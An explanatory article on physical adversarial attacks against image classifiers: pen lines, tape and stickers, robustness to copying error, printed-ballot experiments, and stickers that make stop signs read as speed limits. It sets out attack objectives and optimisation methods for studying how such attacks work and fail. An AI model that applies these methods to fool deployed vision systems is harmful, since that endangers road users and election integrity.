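# Adversarial markings made by hand: lines, tape and stickers on real objects, and why they must survive imperfect copying

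## How a drawn mark differs from altered pixels

An adversarial marking is a line, strip of tape, sticker or word that someone puts on or near a real object to make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer about it. The marking is in plain view. People still recognise a cup with a few strips of black tape around it, but a model that labels photographs may name some other object. Such markings are one kind of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err.

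Two research teams, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, documented adversarial examples in 2013. For the next few years, researchers worked almost entirely on image files, changing pixel values before the model received the image. Around 2016 they began to print altered images and photograph the printouts, and later they made adversarial glasses frames, stickers, hats and T-shirts. Nearly all of these needed a printer. Tape and marker pens are easier to get, but nobody copies a design exactly by hand. Whether an untrained person with a pen is a realistic threat depends a good deal on how much copying error a design can tolerate.

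### Classifiers, losses and attackers

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. The image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). These numbers run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary file, but researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted.

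Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises and all the others stay fixed. Developers use the gradient with respect to the weights to improve the model, while an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient with respect to the image to make the model's answer worse.

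An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and lowers the loss for that label instead. The difference matters when reading results because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

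Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs, which may include probabilities or only a label. An attacker who cannot do even that may design the marking on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box setting between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights.

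Researchers disagree about how dangerous white-box attacks are in practice. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial Scratches* that these attacks pose no serious threat to commercial systems, because providers are unlikely to disclose their models. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose the white-box setting in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and closely approximate its model, and that anyone who builds a defence needs to know what the strongest attacker can do. The second reason justifies studying such attacks even if the first overestimates the attacker's skills, but it doesn't show how likely the attacks are.

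### Many small changes, or a few large ones

The simplest attack on an image file takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient, looks only at whether each slope is positive or negative, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Kurakin and colleagues ran this attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An ε of 2 on the scale of 255, a change people can hardly notice, roughly halved the share of images whose top answer was correct.

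Such small changes work because they add up. To a first approximation, the rise in the loss equals ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, with one slope for each value in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the change to each one raises the loss a little. This kind of change, made directly to the pixel values of an image file, is called a digital perturbation.

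Nobody can draw an invisible adversarial perturbation, because a hand would have to brighten one pixel by less than one per cent, darken its neighbour by as much, and change red, green and blue differently at each point. A black pen on a pale surface instead turns a few hundred neighbouring pixels almost black, changes the three colours together, and can only darken. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not using conventional perturbations. The invisible ones are too fine for a person to apply, and the visible ones that earlier researchers had designed were too intricate to copy without equipment.

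Digital attacks commonly limit the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm) but let the attacker change every value. Attacks with pens and stickers limit the number of pixels changed (the L0 norm) but let the attacker change those pixels as much as the ink allows. The total change can be similar. If one unit takes a value from 0 to 1, moving all 150,528 values by 2/255 adds up to about 1,180 units. A black mark over one per cent of a white image changes about 1,500 values by one unit each, or about 1,500 units in total. However, a digital attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each value in the image, and someone using a pen cannot.

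Drawing lines gives an attacker much less freedom than altering pixels. A straight line of fixed colour and thickness has four coordinates, two for each end, so a design of four lines has 16. The digital attacker adjusts more than nine thousand times as many numbers. Even a careful search may find no four-line design that fools the model, in cases where a digital perturbation would easily succeed. But Giulivi and colleagues stress that having few parameters helps a black-box attacker, who needs fewer queries to search them. A white-box attacker can still use gradients, with the help of a differentiable rasteriser, a program that draws shapes as pixels in a way that lets gradients flow back to the shapes' coordinates. The attacker can then calculate how to move the ends of a line, rather than how to change each pixel, to raise the loss.

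Even a faint perturbation can work as a physical attack if the attacker has a printer. For *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the researchers printed six images and photographed them with a phone. Perturbations from ordinary digital methods did not survive the printing. When the researchers computed the loss on the printed and photographed result, they found equally faint perturbations that in many cases left the model with no correct answers. A person with a pen is therefore limited by what the hand can draw, not by a general rule that only bold marks survive outside the computer.

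### From the design to the model

Between the design and the model's answer a marking passes through several stages, and each can spoil it.

A drawn mark begins as a list of numbers on the attacker's computer, fitted to a digital picture of the object. Someone then copies it onto the real object. A person working by hand may put a line a little too far left, tilt it, or draw it too short. A printer places the mark accurately but gets the colours wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reported significant colour errors even in the best commercial colour 3D printing of the time.

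A physical mark also depends on the surface it is put on. Ink skips on rough material, tape wrinkles, and a flat sticker changes shape on a curved object. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) place ready-made stickers on faces in *Adversarial Sticker*, so they use a 3D model of the face to compute how each sticker bends at each spot. A digital perturbation usually covers the whole picture, including the background, but Eykholt and colleagues note that someone who marks a road sign can't control what stands behind it. For an attack to be deployable, Giulivi and colleagues therefore require the change to stay on the target object and form one small connected region. Khachaturov and colleagues drop the requirement that marks stay on the object, since they also tape lines beside a cup, where the background is a surface within reach.

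A camera photographs the marked object from some distance and angle, in some light, and adds its own noise and blur. The sensor may not register a very faint change. Software then crops the object out of the picture and resizes it to the input size that the model expects. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how distance and resizing both average neighbouring colours together, which smooths away small patterns and weakens the attack. This affects even a pen line, which is coarse compared with digital perturbations. If a white board 600 mm wide fills 60 pixels of the model's input, each pixel covers 10 mm, so a black line 5 mm wide fills half a pixel and reaches the model as mid-grey at best. If the camera is twice as far away, the line fades to a quarter of its full contrast.

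The model receives only the picture that comes out of this chain, so a person looking at the object itself may judge a copy to be excellent and still not know what the model will output.

### Errors that stay and errors that change

Two kinds of error arise between the design of a marking and the picture a camera takes of it. Reproduction error is the difference between the designed marking and the one a person or printer actually makes, and it stays the same once the marking is made. Capture variation covers angle, distance, light, blur and camera noise, and it differs from one picture to the next.

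Eykholt and colleagues list environmental conditions and fabrication error as separate challenges. Luo and Xu (2019), in *Region-Wise Attack*, give each its own remedy. To allow for misplacement, they shift the planned sticker by some pixels in up to eight directions, check whether it still fools the model, and look for the location that tolerates most of the shifts. To allow for changes in the photograph, they score each candidate on many pictures of the object instead of one. They tested the method on 100 photographs of each of three road signs, putting each photograph through ten strengths of blur and ten of contrast. Without the two remedies, targeted attacks succeeded on 63 to 65 per cent of the altered pictures, counting only those that the model classified correctly without the sticker. With the remedies, they succeeded on 87 to 90 per cent. Blur and contrast change the photograph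 but not the sticker's position, so these results don't show how well the chosen locations tolerate a badly placed sticker.

The distinction changes what a success rate means. Guo and colleagues define the rate as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples, but this doesn't specify what counts as one example. If an attack succeeds in 80 per cent of photographs, every copy of the marking might work in four pictures out of five, or four copies out of five might work in every picture while the fifth never works. The average is the same, but the effect on a car that takes many pictures as it approaches is different. In the first case, the car would very probably misread each copy at least once, whereas in the second it would read the object correctly throughout if it met the copy that never works.

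A hundred photographs of one drawing give a hundred samples of the variation between photographs, but only one sample of the error made in copying the design onto the object. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a colour pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object, and the classifier gave the intended wrong label for 82 per cent of the turtle's and 59 per cent of the baseball's. These results are good evidence that a pattern can survive changes of viewpoint, but weak evidence of how well a second print of the same turtle would work.

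Bagley and colleagues deliberately remove reproduction error from their tests. They show each pattern on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, so that differences in printing and placement don't affect the comparison between designs. This is a sensible way to rank designs, but it leaves out reproduction error, which matters most when judging what an attacker with a pen can do. Bagley and colleagues describe most physical testing as limited and qualitative, and *AdvScene* (2026) still calls evaluation limited after a decade of progress in attack design.

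An attacker with access to the model can photograph a finished drawing, test it, and redraw it if it fails. Redrawing can correct copying errors, but it can't prevent later changes in lighting. An attacker without access to the model can't run this test, so they need a design that still works when copied imperfectly by hand.

### Searching for designs that tolerate error

The ordinary way to find a targeted adversarial example is to solve a problem with one picture in it. Write x for the picture of the object, z for the coordinates of the marking, m(z) for the marking drawn at those coordinates, and k for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the z that minimises

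loss( x with m(z), k )

This expression does not penalise fragile designs. If the loss is very low at one exact position and high a millimetre away, the search will still settle on that position.

Robust optimisation replaces the single picture with many simulated ones. Its usual form is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker chooses a range of random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of brightness and added noise, and minimises the average loss over them. With a random reproduction error e added to the coordinates, the objective for a marking becomes

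average over e and t of loss( t( x with m(z + e) ), k )

The program estimates this average because it can't compute it exactly. At each step it draws a few new random errors and transformations, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, and moves the design a little. A position that works only when copied exactly now scores badly, because almost none of the samples land on it. For an untargeted attack, the program instead maximises the average loss for the correct label.

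Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on flat images in simulation. They varied the size from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and the rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, and added shifts, noise and slight changes of brightness. For each of 1,000 images, they picked a wrong label at random, designed a perturbation to produce it, and tested the result under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4 per cent of trials. Without the perturbations, it labelled the transformed images correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so some errors counted as successes in an untargeted attack might have occurred anyway. This hardly affects the targeted results, because the unperturbed images received the chosen label in only 0.01 per cent of trials.

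For the printed objects, they treated the printer's colour errors as another random transformation, alongside lighting and camera noise. The method works for any error the attacker can simulate, so Khachaturov and colleagues use it with simulations of the errors people make when marking by hand.

Athalye and colleagues report that tolerating a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which for a pen would mean more lines or thicker ones. If the range is wide enough, no design works. The method also does not guarantee success outside the range the attacker chose. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that synthetic transformations capture everything that happens outdoors, so they combine these with real photographs of the object from various distances and angles. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) studies the trade-off between the range of transformations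 and the success rate, and notes that earlier work had not examined it.

An average can also hide conditions in which the attack regularly fails. The alternative is to optimise the worst case by minimising the largest loss over a set of transformations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. They took small photographs and made five more versions of each: two flipped, one with altered brightness, one with altered tones and one cropped. Expectation over transformation weights all versions equally. Their method adjusts the weights during optimisation, raising them for versions on which the attack is less successful and lowering them for the rest.

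Against one of the four models, the equal-weight attack worked on 85 per cent of individual pictures, but it worked on all six versions of the same photograph in only 56 per cent of cases. The worst-case method raised the second figure slightly, to 60 per cent, and left the first almost unchanged. The gap between 85 and 56 per cent is more instructive than that gain, because it shows that an attack with a high average success rate can still often fail on at least one version of a photograph.

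Planning for the worst possible error makes little sense when people copy a mark by hand, because a hand may slip by any distance and no design survives every slip. An attacker can instead require the mark to work for errors up to some limit, say 10 mm, and then measure how often people stay within it.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that when a person copies a line, the placement error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 mm. About two thirds of the lines then land within 5 mm of their intended place. Design A fools the model only if the line is within 2 mm of its intended place, while Design B tolerates an error of up to 10 mm. Both work when copied exactly, so a search that doesn't simulate copying errors may not favour either design.

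For design A, the line must fall within 0.4 standard deviations of the centre, which happens with probability 0.31. For design B, the limit is two standard deviations and the probability is 0.95. If each design instead has four lines with independent errors, and all four must be in the right place, the probabilities multiply. Design A then succeeds with probability 0.31⁴, or about 0.009, and design B with probability 0.83. B is about three times as likely to work as A with one line, and almost ninety times as likely with four.

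Much of this comes from the assumptions, as the table shows when they change one at a time.

| Assumption | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent lines, all needed | 0.009 | 0.83 |
| All four lines shift together by the same amount | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Any three of the four lines are enough | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Each line can miss sideways and vertically, 5 mm each | under 0.0001 | 0.56 |
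| A steadier hand, with a standard deviation of 1 mm | 0.83 | nearly 1 |

Assuming that the four errors are independent lowers design A's chance from 0.31 to 0.009. But people who copy a pattern by eye often get the spacing between lines roughly right and put the whole group in the wrong place, and then four lines are no harder to place than one. Requiring every line to be right is also strict, since a model's answer depends on the whole picture and one good line may make up for a poor one. In the last row, the fragile design drawn with a ruler and a steady hand does as well as the tolerant one did before, so a design's tolerance has to be judged against the accuracy of the person drawing it.

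The sharp limits of 2 and 10 mm are a simplification too, though some evidence supports a zone around the best position. Wei and colleagues took 1,000 face photographs from each of two collections and tried one sticker at every permitted position. Among the faces where at least one position fooled the model, the successful positions formed clusters on 96.5 per cent in one collection and 97.8 per cent in the other. Wei and colleagues did not use expectation over transformation, and they report that slightly misplaced stickers still worked well. Near the best position, though, the probability of the wrong label declined gradually with distance.

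The example also leaves out the effect of the camera. If a good copy of design B fools the model in 90 per cent of pictures and a bad copy in none, the average over all copies and pictures is 0.83 × 0.9, or about 75 per cent. Better light or a closer camera might raise the 90 per cent figure, but the 17 copies in every hundred that were drawn badly would still fail in every picture.

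## What printing does to a fine perturbation: the ballot experiments

Printers place marks accurately, so experiments with printed images show how much of a fine perturbation survives when placement is nearly perfect. The largest of these experiments use paper ballots, where software determines whether a voter has filled in the small oval, or bubble, beside a name.

### The first printed photographs

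Kurakin and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2016. They printed ordinary and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and used software to crop each picture from the resulting photo. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

Another attack takes many small steps towards the label the model considers least likely. Before printing, it was much stronger than the one-step attack. With an ε of 16, the model labelled only 1 per cent of the many-step images correctly, against 36 per cent of the one-step images. In photographs of the prints, the many-step attack was the weaker of the two, because the model labelled 60 per cent of its images correctly and still only 36 per cent of the one-step images. Each figure comes from only about 100 images.

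Their explanation is that repeated steps produce subtle changes that work only in exact combination. They also selected images for which the model, before printing, gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.8. Printing and photographing undid the attack on 87.5 per cent of these many-step images, compared with 72 per cent of the successful ones in a random sample. High confidence in a wrong label therefore did not indicate that the attack would survive.

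In simulations, changing brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80 or 90 per cent of many-step attacks. This suggests that losing fine detail harms a perturbation more than a general shift in tone does.

### The ballot task and the models

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained six classifiers to label a bubble as marked or blank. Each image has 40 by 50 grey pixels, or 2,000 values. The simplest model, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each pixel one weight and adds up the results. SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Twins and CaiT are transformers, which compare parts of the image with one another, and each has about 56 million adjustable numbers. As far as the researchers know, no real ballot scanner uses any of the six.

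In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) kept four of these designs and retrained them on images that included ticks, crosses and scribbles. Both studies are white-box.

The usual loss failed on these models even before printing. The models were so confident on easy images that the computer rounded the probability of the correct label to exactly 1, which made the gradient zero and gave the attack no direction in which to change the image. Even with no limit on the size of the changes, ResNet-20 still labelled 64 per cent of the images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between the model's raw scores for the two labels, and its accuracy fell to zero. Without this correction, they could have mistaken a fault in the attack for an effect of printing.

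### Dithering, misalignment and changed intensity

A black-and-white laser printer can only put toner on a spot or leave it bare, so it imitates grey by varying the density of black dots, which is called dithering. Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, describe one common method. Software goes through the pixels in order, rounds each one to black or white, and passes the rounding error to neighbours it has not yet reached. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of 0.6 becomes white, and its neighbours together become 0.4 darker to compensate. This preserves the average shade of an area but not the values of single pixels.

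The printer in the first ballot study had a resolution of 1,200 dots per inch, and the bubble images had 200 pixels per inch, so each pixel covered a square of 6 × 6 = 36 dots. If the printer treated each square separately, it could produce 37 shades, and changing a pixel by 8/255 would add or remove about one dot.

Dithering doesn't remove every perturbation. Lo and Patel tested it as a defence against an attacker who knew about it. It raised an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on the attacked photographs from almost zero to only 9.5 per cent. The ballot attacks were easier to disrupt because they were not designed to account for printing.

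The scanner pulls the paper through at an uneven speed, which stretches the image and causes misalignment. Software then lines up the scan with a reference page and cuts out each bubble. A pixel at this resolution is 0.127 mm wide, and if the scan were still off by half a pixel, each pixel would be averaged with its neighbour. If the attack had brightened one and darkened the other by the same amount, the two changes would cancel. Mahmood and colleagues saw no substantial error from their own alignment, so this probably mattered less than dithering.

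The scans also came out darker and noisier than the original images. On 1,000 unperturbed bubbles, SimpleCNN's accuracy fell from 100 to 75 per cent and ResNet-20's from 100 to 76 per cent. The researchers therefore trained a denoising network on 10,000 pairs of bubbles from before and after printing, which brought both models back above 99 per cent. But the denoiser blurs the image slightly, and the researchers did not account for it in the attacks. The results measure the combined effect of the printer, scanner and denoiser, so they can't isolate the printer's reproduction error.

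### Five hundred blank bubbles

Mahmood and colleagues altered 500 blank bubbles for each model, limiting how much any one pixel could change. They judged changes of up to 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen and up to 16/255 unnoticeable on paper. The table gives the percentage of these bubbles that each model labelled as marked.

| Model | 8/255, file | 8/255, paper | 16/255, file | 16/255, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
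| SVM | 100 | 77.4 | 100 | 100 |
| SimpleCNN | 55.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 1.6 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Twins | 100 | 15.8 | 100 | 15.6 |
| CaiT | 0 | 2.6 | 100 | 86.4 |

At 16/255, the attack succeeded on every bubble in the file, but its success on paper ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across models. The file results didn't show which models were at risk on paper. ResNet-20 was among the easiest to fool in the file but among the hardest on paper. CaiT withstood the weaker attack in the file but was fooled by most printed bubbles at 16/255.

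Some of the errors have little to do with the strength of the attack. The SVM mislabelled 15 per cent of blank bubbles that were printed unaltered. Twins made no such errors, but it mislabelled about 16 per cent of the altered bubbles at every perturbation limit from 4/255 to 64/255. If the perturbation alone caused these errors, raising the limit sixteenfold should have changed the error rate.

### Six kinds of perturbation

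Kamal and colleagues asked which kind of perturbation survives printing best. They tested six attacks at six strengths on four models, with 1,000 bubbles for each combination. This produced 144,000 printed examples, which fill at least 1,500 sheets at 96 bubbles to a page. Six election security experts examined printed samples, and the researchers used their most common choice as the strength at which each kind of perturbation becomes hard to notice.

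Three of the attacks spread their changes over many pixels but limit them differently:

- The L∞ attack may change all 2,000 pixels, each by up to 16/255, or about a sixteenth of the range from black to white.
- The L1 attack limits the sum of all changes to 20 units, where one unit takes a pixel from black to white. It could change 100 pixels by a fifth of the range each.
- The L2 attack squares the changes, adds them up and limits the square root of the total to 2, which makes large changes to single pixels expensive.

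The other three are sparse attacks. At the chosen strengths, two could change only one pixel, and the third could change 20 pixels by up to a quarter of the range of pixel values.

The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 bubbles that each model mislabelled. Half the bubbles were blank and half were marked. Attacks often worked only on the blank ones, so a figure near 50 can mean that the model read almost every blank bubble as marked.

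| Model | L∞, file | L∞, paper | L1, file | L1, paper | L2, file | L2, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 29.2 | 100 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2.9 | 100 | 1.1 |
| CaiT | 50.0 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that L1 was the most effective attack on paper for three of the four models, whereas L2 and L∞ had been more effective before printing. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from VGG-16, where L1 was the weakest of the three attacks before printing and clearly the strongest afterwards. On CaiT, L1 beat L2 by two bubbles in a thousand. ResNet-20 misclassified 2.9 per cent of the printed bubbles altered with L1, hardly more than the 2.4 per cent it misclassified when the printed bubbles were unaltered. On the SVM, the three attacks tied before printing and L2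 had a small lead afterwards.

L1 attacks may do better because they can make larger changes to fewer pixels, and a larger change is less likely to disappear in rounding. But larger changes didn't help the sparse attacks, which could alter very few pixels. One single-pixel attack fooled VGG-16 on half the bubbles in the file and on one in a thousand after printing.

Stronger attacks regained much of the effectiveness lost in printing. Before printing, an L∞ limit of 4/255 was enough to make ResNet-20 mislabel 60 per cent of the bubbles. After printing, a limit sixteen times as large made it mislabel 44 per cent. When a sparse attack could change 200 pixels by any amount, all four models mislabelled about half the bubbles both before and after printing. These changes are the closest in the study to a pen mark, but they cover a tenth of the image, and a person might reasonably say that a blank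 bubble with that much ink in it had been marked.

### Attacks without access to the model

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven black-box attacks. One of them, Square, repeatedly lightens or darkens random squares and keeps the changes that make the model less sure of the correct label. Against ResNet-20, it succeeded on 498 of 500 bubbles in the digital file and on none after printing.

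Another method trains a stand-in model on the target's outputs, runs a white-box attack on the stand-in, and relies on the resulting perturbation to fool the target too. With an L1 limit, it fooled ResNet-20 on 6 per cent of the bubbles as digital images and on 40 per cent once they were printed. It was the most effective method after printing against six of the eight models tested.

For the paper test, the researchers trained a new stand-in model on bubbles they had already printed and scanned, so the two figures come from different designs, and printing itself did not improve the attack. The result instead suggests that an attacker gains by including the copying process in the design. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reported a similar result with photographs, although its printed perturbations still raised the model's loss much less than digital ones.

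### Does a closer copy work better?

Kamal and colleagues also measured how closely each printed perturbation matched its design, using three standard measures:

- Root mean square error takes the difference at each pixel, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. A perfect copy scores 0.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions by summing p × log(p/q) over all values, where p and q are the shares that each distribution gives to a value. It is 0 when the distributions are the same.
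- Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas. A perfect copy scores 1.

None of the measures strongly predicted which attacks would succeed. One of the single-pixel attacks had the best average score on two of them, with an error of 0.054 and a structural similarity of 0.481, but it fooled no model on paper. L1 had the second-worst score on both, at 0.069 and 0.415, yet it was the most effective attack on three models. Kullback-Leibler divergence was a better predictor, since the three attacks that spread their changes scored better on it than the sparse ones, which mostly failed. But L2 and L∞ also scored better on it than L1.

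A print can have a low error score even if it has lost the whole attack, as the single-pixel attack shows. If a print lost the altered pixel completely but was perfect everywhere else, its root mean square error would be at most √(1/2000), or 0.022, which is lower than the average for any attack in the study.

More generally, these measures ignore how strongly each pixel affects the model's loss. Suppose two copies each have one pixel wrong by 0.2. If the slope of the loss at that pixel is 10 in the first copy and 0.1 in the second, the loss changes by 2 in the first and 0.02 in the second, although both have the same root mean square error. The direction of the error also matters, since an error can strengthen the attack.

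The share of pixels that differ after printing is also a poor measure of how much of an attack's effect survives. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34 per cent of the pixels in printed patches differed from the digital design. The digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, and the printed patches still lowered it to 0.90.

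Judging a copy by eye is no safer, because neatness isn't a reliable sign that the copy kept the few details that mattered. The ballot results don't show that careful copying is useless, because Kamal and colleagues compared averages for six different attacks, some of which were already weak before printing. To learn whether a closer copy of a given design works better, researchers would have to print that design many times and compare the copies that succeed with those that fail.

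## Black and white stickers on a stop sign

The scanner in the ballot experiments captured every bubble from the same distance and angle. In the view of a camera in a moving car, a road sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the picture, and fine perturbations work poorly under such changes. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which is a program that finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. From half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered with a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones. The perturbation made little difference at the longer distance, but the comparison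 is weak because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs.

At about the same time, Eykholt and colleagues used a few large marks instead. They developed a method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), for designing black and white stickers that make a classifier label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### The three terms of the objective

RP2 searches for the change δ that minimises a sum of three terms:

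λ × size(M × δ) + print penalty(M × δ) + average over pictures i of loss( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M × δ), k )

Here δ is the change to each pixel value, and k is again the intended wrong label. M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M sets every change outside the chosen region to zero, so the design stays on the sign. The weight λ controls how much the size of the change counts. When Eykholt and colleagues raised λ for a right-turn sign, the result looked like a faded arrow.

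The print penalty comes from Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who printed adversarial glasses frames in 2016. It needs a list of colours that the printer can produce. For each colour c in the design, the program measures the distance to every printable colour p and multiplies these distances together. It then adds up the products:

print penalty = sum over c of ( product over p of |c − p| )

The product is zero if c matches any printable colour. For a printer limited to black (0) and white (1), the penalty is zero for both of those colours, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for mid-grey, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a dark grey of 0.1. The search uses grey only where it helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty discourages unprintable colours, but it doesn't simulate random colour errors, unlike the method Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D-printed turtle.

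The last term uses expectation over transformation, which here means averaging over both real photographs of the sign and pictures that the program has cropped, brightened or distorted. The function Tᵢ fits the marking to each picture, so if the sign is tilted, the marking tilts with it.

### Position first, then colour

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the attack's success depended on where the mask was, so they ran the search twice. In the first run, the mask covered the whole sign, and they measured the size of the change with the L1 norm. This norm penalises large changes to a few pixels less heavily than the L2 norm does, so the search can concentrate changes where they help most. The researchers then placed a smaller mask where the changes had gathered and ran the search again with the L2 norm to find the colours inside it.

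Part of this procedure depends on human judgement, and the code for finding the positions isn't public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published for stop signs.

The mask also determines what the stickers look like to people. Eykholt and colleagues shaped one set of stickers like graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", and another like abstract art. They reasoned that people expect vandalism on street signs and ignore it, so a marking in plain view could "hide in the human psyche". This is plausible, but they didn't test this idea on observers.

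### Tests from fixed positions and from a car

The researchers trained two classifiers as targets for their attack. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognises 17 common American signs and labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. Its accuracy was 95.7 per cent on its test images and 99.4 per cent on 181 of the researchers' own photographs of stop signs.

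For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each marked sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 and 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the intended label. They counted only positions from which the classifier had classified the unmarked sign correctly. For the driving tests, they mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

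| Marking on the stop sign | Model | Successes from 15 fixed positions | Success rate in frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues do not report how many frames they used from the drives. The 84.8 per cent figure could come from as few as 33 frames, with 28 successes.

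The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or closer, and worked from all seven positions farther away. The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN from every position, but sometimes by a small margin. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the model gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they later cropped at random, keeping at least most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in 70 per cent of pictures on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The models misclassified 90 and 100 per cent of the pictures, respectively. Imprecise cropping made the intended label less likely but hardly improved the models' accuracy.

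The method also worked on household objects. One sticker on a microwave oven made Inception-v3, a general-purpose image classifier, label the oven a phone in 9 of 10 pictures. A sticker on a coffee mug made the model label the mug a cash machine in 10 of 14.

### Errors that the search left out

RP2 allows for changes in viewpoint, light and cropping, and for the limits of a printer, but not for a person putting a sticker in the wrong place. Random cropping and tilting move the sign and its stickers together, as a new camera position would, whereas a misplaced sticker is shifted relative to the sign.

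The experiments also provide little evidence about how much placement matters. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that "region mismatches" may explain the weaker results of the graffiti stickers, which could mean that misplacement made the attack somewhat less effective. In their next study, they printed a full-size stop sign, cut the stickers out of it, and used the print as a stencil to position them on a real sign. A stencil keeps placement errors small, so the results don't show what happens when someone places stickers by eye. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* assumes that errors in making physical stickers would weaken an attack, and so treats its digital results as the worst case for the model.

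### The dispute over detectors

A car's software has to find a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the marked signs about as well as unmarked ones. Lu and colleagues published no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need statistical tests.

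They argued that the original tests had made the attack too easy. Cropping a picture close to the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant. No application needs a classifier for signs that someone has already cropped. A detector has to choose its own box around the sign, and it does this inaccurately, so the stickers' positions within the box vary. YOLO also uses the area around the box, which the attacker can't change.

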